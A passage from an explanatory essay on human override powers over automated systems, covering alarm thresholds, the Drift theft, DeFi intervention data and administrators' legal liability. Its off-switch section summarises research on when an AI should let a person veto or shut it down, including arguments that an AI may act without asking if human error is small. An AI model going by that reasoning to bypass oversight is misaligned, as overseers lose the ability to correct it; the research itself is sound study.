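OpenAI now says it will notify those affected before it fully understands an incident. Kwon told the hearing on 6 October that the company monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. This had let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Australian government was considering making such reports compulsory, which OpenAI said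 it would welcome.

### Designing for the time people need

When harm builds up faster than people can respond, the software needs a limit that works without them. This limit is best placed at the last point before an action leaves the system, because a check there catches faults from every earlier stage. Knight had several controls before orders reached its router but too few after that point. The insurer could compare its payments every 10 seconds with the usual total for that period. If they were more than twice that total, the software would switch to its prepared mode, which pays each claimant 300 euros. At 10,000 euros a minute, the fault would cost roughly 1,700 euros before the switch. The employee could then spend an hour finding the cause while claimants still had money for a hotel.

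An automatic limit catches only what its designers thought to measure. If the software paid normal amounts to the wrong people, the total would look right. A person who knows the business might notice when claimants start calling, so it makes sense to give her unusual cases and complaints instead of a screen of ordinary payments. The experiments suggest that she should form her own view of a case before seeing the software's decision.

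Staffing should be based on the busiest hour that a single shared cause could produce. An organisation that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people when a power cut, a supplier's change or a bad update affects all its systems at once. If it cannot afford enough staff for that hour, the systems need a safe way to wait or continue without an answer, and a driverless taxi at a junction cannot safely wait in the road.

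Drills show how long each step takes. The insurer could send a false alert on a Friday night and time how long the employee needs to see it, log in and stop payments on a test copy of the software. It might discover that her login had expired. Drills also carry risks. After a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that mistake but did not check more broadly whether it could stop faulty orders, and it was unable to stop them when they occurred ten months later.

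The person who receives the alert also needs permission in advance to act on it. If she has to find a manager first, the failure continues while she looks. Arbitrum's council, which needs nine signatures to act, took more than two days to move the stolen ether in April. Her instructions should state a threshold and a default action, such as stopping payments if the total has doubled and nobody can explain why within five minutes. Someone else can look for the cause. At Knight, the same technology team tried to diagnose and repair the router while it was trading, and nobody had the separate job of disconnecting it.

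## Whether the power to intervene prevents more harm than it causes

If the insurer's employee can stop payments without asking a manager, her login becomes more useful to a thief. An intervention power therefore costs something even in years when nobody uses it, and an owner has to compare that cost with the losses the power is likely to prevent. For one year, the comparison is roughly:

value = (failures × chance of a correct intervention × loss avoided) − (wrongful interventions × cost of each) − (chance of capture × loss from capture) − lost user trust

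Capture means that someone who shouldn't have the power gains control of it, whether by theft, bribery, deception or threats.

### An invented example

Suppose a lending application holds 100 million euros in deposits and has a serious failure every two years on average. Its administrator can rewrite the code. She handles four failures in five correctly and saves 5 million euros each time. Twice a year she intervenes when nothing is wrong, which costs 50,000 euros. There is a 1 per cent chance each year that a thief gains control of her power and takes all the deposits. Some users stay away because she has this power, which costs the owner 300,000 euros a year.

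The alternative is an administrator who can only pause the application. A pause saves less, because it can't recover money or correct the fault. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Power to rewrite | Power to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | 0.5 × 0.8 × €5m = €2.0m | 0.5 × 0.8 × €4m = €1.6m |
| Wrongful interventions | 2 × €0.05m = €0.1m | 2 × €0.05m = €0.1m |
| Capture | 1% × €100m = €1.0m | 1% × €5m = €0.05m |
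| Lost user trust | €0.3m | €0.3m |
| Net yearly value | €0.6m | €1.15m |

The power only to pause prevents 400,000 euros less harm a year but reduces the expected cost of capture by 950,000. A thief who can only pause the application can't withdraw the deposits. He could still demand a ransom or bet on a fall in the price of the application's token, so the table lists the loss as 5 million euros instead of zero.

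The power to rewrite is expected to cause more harm than it prevents once the yearly chance of capture exceeds 1.6 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the power to pause. Rewriting is the better choice of the two only if the chance of capture is below about 0.4 per cent a year, or one capture in roughly 240 years. An owner would need great confidence in the key-holders to believe the chance is that low.

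### The takeover of Drift

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about 280 million dollars from Drift, a trading application on the Solana blockchain, through what Drift called a "rapid takeover of Drift's Security Council administrative powers" (Fortune, 2026). Drift said that its code had no bug and that it had no evidence of stolen seed phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet can recreate its keys.

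The council had five members, and any two could act. Coinspeaker's *Drift Says $270M Crypto Hack Was a Six-Month North Korean Intelligence Operation* (2026) reports that the thieves posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then obtained approvals from two council members. The security firm BlockSec attributes this to phishing or misleading signing requests, so the members probably didn't know what they were approving.

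A signed transaction on Solana normally expires, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone submits it. The thieves could therefore collect approvals and wait. According to the timeline in Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, they had set up durable nonce accounts linked to two council members by 23 March. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March for its own reasons, but by 30 March the thieves again had two of the five approvals.

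On 1 April, they used those approvals to transfer administrative control to themselves. According to BlockSec, they then added a fake asset as collateral, inflated its recorded price, relaxed the withdrawal limits, and borrowed real assets against it. They drained the vaults in less than a minute. Drift suspended deposits and withdrawals after the attack had begun.

If the council's power had been limited to pausing Drift, the same two approvals would have let the thieves interrupt trading but not take the money. QuillAudits, a security company that sells monitoring services, notes that the new council had no timelock. A one-day timelock would have given the other three members time to notice the transfer and cancel it, if the design let them. Requiring more approvals would have forced the thieves to deceive more people.

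The damage went beyond the stolen sum. *Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* reports that by 4 June, Drift's token had fallen about 80 per cent from its value before the theft. It also reports that investigators from the security firm Mandiant attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, could also have intervened in the theft by freezing its tokens. The investigator ZachXBT complained that Circle had six hours to freeze stolen USDC while the thieves moved it to Ethereum. Drift's users were harmed both because one group's power to intervene was too easy to capture and because Circle was too slow to use its own.

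### Estimating the chance of capture

One theft shows what a capture can cost but not how often captures happen. Published totals for stolen keys are a poor measure of that frequency. They would exaggerate the risk, because many stolen keys open wallets that hold money and give no control over anyone else's software. They could also leave out Drift, because its council members approved the transactions with keys they still held.

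Drift lost more than the 197 million dollars that Elem and Talmon record for the lending application Euler in 2023, which had no immediate override for an attacker to capture. Attackers who capture administrators' powers can therefore cause losses as large as those from major thefts that exploit the software itself. In Elem and Talmon's data, the most frequent causes of loss are faulty logic and failures of access control (control over who may use which function), but neither category separates captured administrators from other failures.

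A record free of captures is weak evidence of safety. Elem and Talmon cite a survey that found active functions for freezing funds on 16 of 166 blockchain networks. If each of the 16 had a 1.6 per cent yearly chance of capture, the break-even point in the example, there would be a 28 per cent chance of no captures in five years. An owner whose single network has avoided capture for five years has even less evidence that it is safe.

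The chance of capture also depends on how much a thief can gain. Drift's attackers spent six months and a million dollars because the council's powers gave access to hundreds of millions. Nobody would spend as much to capture a power that only pauses deposits. Narrowing a power should therefore reduce both the chance of capture and the resulting loss, which makes the pause more attractive than it appears in the table.

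### How much interventions save

The example assumes that the administrator intervenes successfully in 80 per cent of failures. Elem and Talmon examined 52 documented interventions and scored how well each contained the loss. The scores appear to measure the share of the threatened money that each intervention saved.

| Who intervened | Cases | Average containment | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
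| Key-holders | 38 | 38.0% | About 30 minutes |
| Councils | 9 | 54.4% | 60–90 minutes |
| Votes | 5 | 87.8% | Days to weeks |

If interventions in the invented example saved 38 per cent of a 5-million-euro loss, they would prevent 0.95 million euros of harm a year instead of 2 million. The power to rewrite would then cost the owner 450,000 euros a year more than it saved, and even at the councils' average it would cost 40,000 more. At 38 per cent, the power to pause would still be worth 500,000 euros a year.

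Elem and Talmon regard councils as the best compromise between key-holders and general votes. Nine cases are too few to establish this, and councils may have handled thefts that were easier to contain. The high score for votes is even less informative, because in two of the five cases someone had frozen the money before the vote, so the voters were deciding how to recover it.

The results are also uneven. Interventions that affected a whole application or network contained 40.4 per cent of the loss on average, but the median was 10 per cent, because the typical one saved little and a few saved nearly everything. Interventions aimed at one account or function had a median of 25.8 per cent and were slightly faster, so choosing a smaller target doesn't seem to reduce the chance of success.

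Losses are just as uneven. Elem and Talmon count 601 technical exploits in which an intervention was possible, with total losses of 9.6 billion dollars. Fewer than 50 of them caused about 80 per cent of the damage. The example's average loss of 2.5 million euros a year might therefore come from a single loss of 50 million every 20 years. If an administrator did nothing useful for a decade, the owner could conclude that the power was worthless when the failure that would justify it had simply not happened yet.

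### Powers that were missing or too slow

The clearest evidence that a pause can help comes from Balancer, an application for exchanging tokens. Its designers gave some pools of tokens a pause function that expired after a fixed period, so that the pools would eventually become immutable. In November 2025, thieves exploited a rounding error and drained older pools whose pause function had expired. The function still worked in the newer pools, and the team used it to stop the attack there after a monitoring service raised an alert.

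Both groups of pools faced the same attack, so the comparison is better than most. But it leaves out the risk of capture, so it can't show that the pause was worth having over the whole life of the pools. Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause expire only after the code has passed specific security tests, not simply on a date chosen in advance.

A power to intervene can also take too long to use. In September 2021, an update to the lending application Compound contained an error that gave some users far too many reward tokens. Nobody could switch off the payments, and any correction had to go through a vote and a timelock, which took about a week. Users collected tokens worth tens of millions of dollars in the meantime.

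Compound's users had approved the faulty update through the same slow procedure. The delay gave them a chance to inspect the code, but nobody caught the error in time. A separate power to pause reward payments would have limited the loss without letting its holder redirect any tokens.

Stolen money can sometimes be recovered without an override. Euler's users got theirs back after negotiations with the thief, but that depended on the thief's willingness to negotiate, which users can't count on or control.

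### Interventions that fail or cause harm

The formula assigns a value of zero to an incorrect intervention during a failure, but some incorrect interventions increase the loss. Knight Capital's attempt to repair its router, for example, triggered the same fault on seven more servers. In the invented example, 20 per cent of interventions go wrong. If each of these added 3 million euros to the loss, the expected cost would rise by 300,000 euros a year, half the net value of the power to rewrite.

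Emergency repairs are risky because the people making them have less time to test the change and may not yet understand the fault. A pause can also cause harm, but it is usually easier to reverse, because the administrator can lift it when she realises that she was wrong. If she has replaced the code, she may first have to work out which transactions the new version has affected.

A freeze can fail because its designers overlooked a way around it. During the Balancer attack, Sonic Labs froze the suspected thief's addresses on its own network within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief signed permissions that let an unfrozen address move the tokens. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5 per cent of the funds were lost. A drill with test tokens might have revealed the gap.

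Interventions also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Elem and Talmon count the harm to them once, however long the pause lasts, because they argue that a three-hour pause doesn't do three times the damage of a one-hour pause. They suggest valuing a halt of the whole application at one minute's trading volume, multiplied by a factor for how strongly its community objects to intervention. A fixed value may be reasonable for traders who can go elsewhere, but it is wrong for the insurer's claimants and for borrowers locked out of a paused lending application, whose losses grow the longer the pause lasts.

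The length of a mistaken pause can determine whether the power is worthwhile. If each of the two mistaken interventions in the example lasted a weekend and cost 500,000 euros, the power to rewrite would cause a net loss of 300,000 euros a year. The administrator could reduce that cost by letting pauses expire unless somebody renews them.

### Putting a price on trust

The owner loses the business of users who prefer software that nobody can change, but it is hard to say how much that is worth. Elem and Talmon suggest multiplying the application's market value by a discount for the power, and then adjusting for how its community feels about intervention:

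cost of lost trust = market value × discount × (1 − sentiment)

Sentiment runs from −1 for complete hostility to +1 for complete approval. For an application worth 100 million euros with a discount of 0.3 per cent, neutral sentiment gives the 300,000 euros in the example.

A program scored the sentiment of 271 forum and social media posts. The average was +0.028, close to neutral. Posts about the recovery at StakeWise averaged +0.210, while those about one intervention at Aave averaged −0.201. Across this range, the cost of lost trust in the example would vary only from about 237,000 to 360,000 euros.

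The discount matters more, and it is mostly a guess. A program that scores words may also mark a post as negative because it discusses a theft, even if the post's author supports the rescue. Elem and Talmon advise using such costs to structure a decision, since designers can't observe them directly.

Owners can sometimes recover trust by giving up a power. After StakeWise's key-holders used their power to recover the stolen tokens, the team started a vote on renouncing it. Giving it up would remove the risk of capture, but also the chance of another rescue.

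### The off-switch game

Part of this question has a precise mathematical answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine designed to benefit a person should let her switch it off. The model also shows when it is useful to give a person a veto over a machine's actions.

The machine can take an action immediately, propose it to the person and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. U is the action's benefit to her compared with switching the machine off, which counts as zero. U is negative if the action would harm her. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value.

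If the machine acts at once, the expected benefit is E[U], the probability-weighted average of the possible values of the action's benefit, U. If it switches itself off, the benefit is zero. The best it can achieve without asking is therefore max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two. If it asks, the administrator allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the expected benefit is E[max(U, 0)].

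On average, asking can never be worse than acting without asking or not acting. For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and zero, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and zero. Asking is strictly better whenever the action could either help or harm.

Suppose the insurer's software proposes to pay a batch of claims. The batch has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, in which case paying it is worth 10,000 euros to the insurer and its customers together. It has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, in which case paying it does 40,000 euros of harm.

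- Paying without asking is worth 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 40,000 = 5,000 euros on average.
- Asking an employee who always knows the right answer is worth 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,000 euros.

In the model, asking her costs nothing and her veto is worth 4,000 euros per batch. If her time and the delay to claimants cost more than that, the software should pay claims without asking her.

### When the person makes mistakes

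Whether the power to intervene prevents more harm than it causes depends on the person making the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Even if the car has a fault, a toddler with a large red off switch is unlikely to press it at the right moment.

They also worked out how much error the arrangement can tolerate when the machine's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve and the person errs more often when little is at stake. The advantage of waiting for her decision is then:

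advantage = (variance of U × her responsiveness) − (size of the average U × chance that she overrules the machine)

An administrator's responsiveness is how much more likely she becomes to allow an action as its benefit increases. Waiting for her decision is most useful when the software is unsure whether the action is good and she can tell good actions from bad. If she blocks actions at random, her responsiveness is zero and her veto can only do harm.

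*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes the restriction to bell curves and allows different error rates for good and bad actions. In this version, the benefit of asking the administrator is the expected gain from the good actions she allows minus the expected harm from the bad ones she allows.

The two kinds of error have very different effects. An overseer whose only error is approving too much is less useful than she could be, but never worse than having no overseer. Suppose the insurer's employee approves every correct batch but lets through 40 per cent of the bad ones, about the rate at which students with an automated aid missed events in the flying experiment. Asking her is still worth 9,000 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 40,000 = 7,400 euros, well above the 5,000 from paying automatically.

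If she also rejects 30 per cent of the correct batches, the value falls to 4,700 euros, and the insurer would do better without her. Making inattentive overseers more suspicious could therefore cause a net loss if it leads them to stop too many correct batches.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a very small human error rate can make it better for an AI to act without asking. In the paper's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, so her veto adds only 0.5. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

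Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask in that case if Rob's initial estimate is sound. But the off switch was meant to protect people when the machine's judgement is wrong, and an overconfident machine would have the same reason to ignore Alice. Neth is most concerned about irreversible actions, such as a climate project that permanently turns the sky orange. He also distinguishes learning from deferring, because a machine may have every reason to listen to a person's answer and still disregard it.

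Other replies reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) allows for mistakes in the machine's programming, including its model of what people value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people reason imperfectly, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. But designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it would then be of little use.

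The person who can shut a system down may also be the wrong person to make that decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a hypothetical AI that manages a city's electricity grid and defers to one individual on whether to shut down, and many people could suffer or die as a result. In the insurer's case, the calculation works only if U includes the harm to claimants, and an employee whose manager judges her by the insurer's losses may leave that harm out.

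### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person and the software each have information the other lacks, it can be a mistake for the software to ask her every time before acting, even if she reasons perfectly.

In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant can detect which version the available code suits. The four combinations of computer and code are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of zero.

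| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the administrator should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running the old code without asking, since its worst outcome is a harmless failure, and asking only about the new code, which can crash the computer.

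If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and do at least as well. When one side knows everything the other does, that side can safely decide alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can mean the assistant should ask less often. More data on the insurer's monitoring screen would therefore not automatically justify giving the employee more decisions.

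These models assume that nobody is trying to deceive the person, whereas the thieves deceived Drift's council. An employee who approves 40 per cent of bad batches does limited damage when only one batch in ten is bad, but a thief submits only bad batches and can keep trying. If the employee's chance of approving each one stays at 40 per cent, a thief who tries three times has a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one approved.

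## What an administrator should be personally liable for

The size of a loss is not enough reason to make an administrator pay for it or to prosecute her. She may have checked a thief's third fraudulent batch as carefully as anyone could before letting it through. But she might have failed to act, for instance by leaving an alert unread until Saturday, or acted wrongly, by stopping payments over a false alarm or installing a repair that spread the fault. She might also have abused her power by pushing through her brother's rejected claim, or concealed a failure by deleting the alert from the log.

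An administrator who fails to act or acts wrongly has usually made an honest mistake, and punishing either mistake can cause more of the other. Abuse and concealment are normally deliberate, so the law can punish them severely without making careful administrators hesitate to act.

### How liability changes the decision to stop

Suppose an alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real. Ignoring a real alarm would cost a million euros, and stopping the software costs 20,000 euros either way. Ignoring the alarm therefore costs 50,000 euros on average (0.05 × 1,000,000), so the administrator should stop the software. Stopping has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above 2 per cent (20,000 ÷ 1,000,000).

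An administrator who thinks only of her own money may decide differently, depending on what the law makes her pay for.

| She pays for | She stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops only | Only if she is certain | She ignores the 5 per cent alarm, at an average cost of €50,000 |
| Losses after ignored alarms only | At every alarm | At a 0.1 per cent alarm, she spends €20,000 to avoid an average loss of €1,000 |
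| Harm from departing from a 2 per cent threshold | Above 2 per cent | She makes the right choice, if she and the court estimate the chance correctly |

If an administrator pays only for needless stops, stopping at the 5 per cent alarm costs her 19,000 euros on average, while ignoring it costs her nothing. The threshold in the last row is a negligence standard, so she pays nothing if she follows it, even when her decision turns out badly.

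The American judge Learned Hand described negligence in similar terms in 1947. He wrote that an owner should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. The court reduced the compensation due to the barge's owner, who employed the attendant, because the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

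### Limited wealth, hindsight and insurance

A simpler rule would make the administrator pay for every stop and every loss, however careful she was. If she had unlimited money, she would still stop the software whenever the chance of a loss exceeded 2 per cent. But if she had only 100,000 euros, she could lose no more than that by ignoring an alarm, so she would stop it only when the chance exceeded 20 per cent. She would ignore a 15 per cent alarm, although the expected loss from ignoring it is 150,000 euros.

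The negligence standard works better when the administrator has limited wealth. Ignoring the 5 per cent alarm costs her 5,000 euros on average, while stopping the software costs her nothing. However, her employer can easily reverse this incentive. If her manager would withhold a 6,000-euro bonus after any stoppage, she is better off ignoring the alarm.

Courts also have to estimate the chance of harm after they know what happened. In 1995, the legal researchers Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought the flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who knew the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

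Personal liability could make an administrator too cautious. She should ignore an alarm that has a 1 per cent chance of being real, but if it turns out to be real, a court may believe the chance had looked like 5 per cent. Needless stops seldom lead to lawsuits, so she may decide that stopping is safer for her. If she receives 100 such alarms a year, stopping every time costs 2 million euros and prevents average losses of 1 million.

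Insurance lets victims recover more than the administrator owns, but it also gives her less reason to be careful. An excess, the part of each claim that she pays herself, restores some of that incentive. The insurer can also require drills or refuse to renew her policy. Cover may be too expensive for a freelancer. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a 5-million-euro claim, the insurer needs to charge 50,000 euros a year before expenses, which may be more than the administrator's entire fee.

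### Whether control over code creates a duty to use it

A negligence claim also requires a duty to the person who lost money. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, tried to establish such a duty in London by suing developers of several bitcoin networks. It claimed that it owned bitcoin worth about $4 billion in April 2021 and that hackers had taken the private keys. It demanded a patch that would move the coins to an address it controlled.

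The developers replied that they belonged to a large, shifting group with no such power, and that miners would refuse to run the patch. The High Court ruled against Tulip in March 2022. The judge found that even if Tulip's version of the facts was true, Tulip had no realistic prospect of showing that the developers owed it the duty it claimed.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023). Lord Justice Birss noted that the developers held the passwords to the official code, so an owner who found a bug and wrote a fix could not install it without their agreement. He thought it arguable that owners had therefore entrusted their property to the developers, which would make the developers fiduciaries, obliged to put the owners' interests before their own.

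He then considered what that duty might require. The least controversial part was a duty not to add a feature that benefited the developers at the expense of owners' security. A duty to fix reported bugs would go further, but he considered that arguable too. Tulip's demand went further still. He acknowledged that accepting it would significantly develop the law, but he thought the demand realistic, partly because writing a rescue patch is the same kind of work that developers normally do.

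Tulip had made its claim more reasonable during the case. The developers would now have to act only after a court had decided who owned the coins, so they would not have to judge the dispute themselves. They might still face contradictory orders from courts in different countries. Birss accepted that this concern might be real, but did not think it justified dismissing the claim before trial.

The judges decided only that the claim deserved a trial. Tulip abandoned it before trial, on 16 April 2024, after Wright lost a separate case about whether he was Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Law360's *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024) reports that the developers were awarded costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the winner. The court therefore never decided how much control the developers had, as The Barrister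 Group's *The Tulip Trading case and the future of liability in Web3* explains.

The reasoning would be easier to apply to a formally appointed administrator, who has agreed to use her power and cannot claim to be one of a changing group of people. It fits the insurer's employee less well. Birss contrasted the bitcoin developers with a bank's programmers, who answer to the bank's board. Similarly, even an employee with the only login works for an organisation that has its own duties to its customers.

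### What English lawyers expect for AI

Two years after Tulip gave up, its case influenced advice about AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared the statement with a wider group of experts. It does not bind the courts.

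The taskforce thinks that a developer who has issued updates to address risks is more likely to have accepted a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* warns of an obvious danger that developers will avoid that duty by no longer helping users. It answers that a court might find a duty anyway, and that leaving a known fault unfixed makes both harm and a lawsuit more likely. This is persuasive for a company that sells the software, but a volunteer who has fixed one bug in a free program may reasonably conclude that it would be safer never to work on it again.

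The UKJT's legal statement on AI harms gives employers little reason to leave AI unsupervised. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers developers or deployers highly likely to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have. A&O Shearman reports that professionals who use AI are likely to be negligent if they fail to oversee its output.

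Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, does not cover the acts of software. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the rule requires a wrong by another person, and that an AI system is not a legal person. A claimant therefore has to show that the company or one of its employees was careless. An alert the overseer left unread is convenient evidence of carelessness, so the claimant may focus on her even though her employer would pay.

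Her inaction could also reduce what her employer recovers from someone else. The taskforce cites a user's failure to intervene when errors first appear as an example of contributory negligence. Suppose the home insurer sued its supplier for 300,000 euros after a night of overpayments. If the court thought the insurer was one-third to blame because nobody answered the alert, it would award 200,000 euros.

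### Token holders as partners

A person who helps run a DAO may also become liable for its debts, even if she made no mistake, because a court may treat the DAO as a general partnership. American courts have given different answers about who counts as a partner or member.

The company bZeroX ran a trading application and in 2021 transferred control of it to what became the Ooki DAO. Latham & Watkins' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, accused the founders of trying to make the business "enforcement-proof". The CFTC treated token holders as members only if they had voted.

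Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO. In June 2023, Judge William Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542 and permanently barred it from operating its website, according to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. DL News noted that no individual member was found liable and that it was unclear how the CFTC would collect the money. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* pointed out that anyone who defended the DAO could have exposed themselves to liability as a member. A judgment in an undefended case also carries little weight as a precedent.

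Victims of a 2021 hack separately sued the same DAO under its earlier name. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, a California court ruled at a preliminary stage that anyone who held the governance token at the relevant time could be liable for all of the DAO's wrongs. The CFTC had taken a narrower view of membership.

The Lido ruling of November 2024 gave more weight to what investors did. Lido lets people earn rewards on their ether. Andrew Samuels bought its LDO tokens, sold them at a loss and sued, claiming that they were unregistered securities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) notes that the defendants included four venture capital firms, although Samuels did not claim to have bought the tokens from them.

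In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, the judge decided that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership, whose members could be liable for its activities. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. He let the claim continue against three investors but not against a fourth, Robot Ventures. Samuels had accused the three of actively helping to manage the DAO, according to Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*.

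None of these rulings ordered a token holder to pay as a partner. But if liability depends on active participation, a security council member who signs a rescue transaction is at greater risk than one who never responds. A DAO can reduce this risk by registering as a limited liability company, as Wyoming allows.

Protecting developers who lack control would not solve the council's problem. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed a version of the CLARITY Act, an American bill on cryptocurrency markets, that would exempt developers from money transmission rules if they could not move users' assets on their own authority. The exemption might cover one of twelve key-holders, because she can do nothing alone, but it would not cover a sole administrator whose key gives that control.

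### What "reasonable steps" meant at TSB

Bank regulators have more experience judging individuals by how they responded to a risk. Over a weekend in April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system. Online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully.

In its *Final Notice* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer, for failing to take "reasonable steps" to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. The supplier, SABIS, belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company, and Abarca had run its Spanish business before joining TSB.

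Two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the system would be ready. Parts of the letter described what the company expected to happen, and some tests were unfinished. SABIS also relied on its subcontractors' assurances, which contained reservations. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined those assurances critically. He told the board that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation, but the board's papers did not include the letter.

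Abarca also had earlier warnings, because TSB had already launched some services on the new system and each launch had run into problems. He did not have the bank formally reassess whether SABIS could manage the rest. The regulator concluded that his conduct was outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move from the previous November.

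Abarca's fine was 15 per cent of his annual income, or 116,600 pounds, reduced to 81,620 because he settled early. TSB paid the same regulator 18.9 million pounds. Abarca's fine was therefore large enough to matter to him but small compared with the bank's, and neither fine compensated customers. Scaling a penalty to income also avoids fining people more than they could ever pay.

Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* observes that the finding concerned the assurance Abarca himself gave the board. The finding left open whether a manager could be liable for subordinates' failings. The most useful lesson for a technical administrator is that if a supplier writes that its stop function works, she should ask when someone last tested it, and she should read the result.

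### Concealment at Uber and disclosure at SolarWinds

American authorities have taken legal action against two security chiefs over what they said about security failures. Joe Sullivan was Uber's head of security in November 2016, when hackers told the company that they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier, he had testified under oath about Uber's security to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating a previous breach.

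Sullivan did not tell the commission. Uber paid the hackers 100,000 dollars through a programme meant to reward researchers for reporting bugs, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The company disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony.

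Judge Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access. Prosecutors had not charged him with letting the hackers in, so the conviction does not suggest that security chiefs risk prison for an honest failure.

The SolarWinds case came closer to punishing a security failure itself. Hackers whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about weaknesses that employees had discussed internally.

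In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how the company had described the attack after discovering it. He found that those claims relied on hindsight and speculation. He let the commission continue with a fraud claim about a security statement that the company had published on its website before the attack became known. The commission dropped that claim in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same matter. Brown was a defendant for two years but was never found liable.

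Sullivan's case shows why concealment needs its own penalty. Suppose an administrator will lose her job if she admits that she intervened late, and that this will cost her 50,000 euros. If she alters the log, there is a 10 per cent chance she will be caught. To deter her, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 500,000 euros, which is more than most people own. The law can threaten prison instead, or employers can reduce what she loses by admitting the mistake. If admitting it cost her only 5,000 euros, a penalty for concealment just above 50,000 euros would be enough.

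### Conditions for holding her liable

An administrator can follow a threshold only if her employer gives her the authority to stop the software without asking a manager, information that distinguishes a real alarm from a false one, and enough time to act on it. She also needs the competence to understand that information. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to provide much of this for high-risk systems, but doesn't make the overseer's own liability depend on it.

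An administrator who thinks the monitoring is inadequate should also be free to decline the appointment, or resign from it, without being punished. Otherwise, the company could assign her a risk she could not reduce. She must be equally free to refuse an instruction to keep faulty software running. If her manager overrules her in writing, the manager should be responsible for the result.

On Friday night, the insurer's employee had the login but probably did not meet the other conditions. She had one alert on a phone, no colleague on duty and no written threshold. It would be unfair to hold her liable for what happened in the hours before she understood the problem. Her position would be closer to that of the Uber test driver in Arizona if she had agreed to answer alerts within 15 minutes, had practised the procedure, and had then turned her phone off to watch a film.

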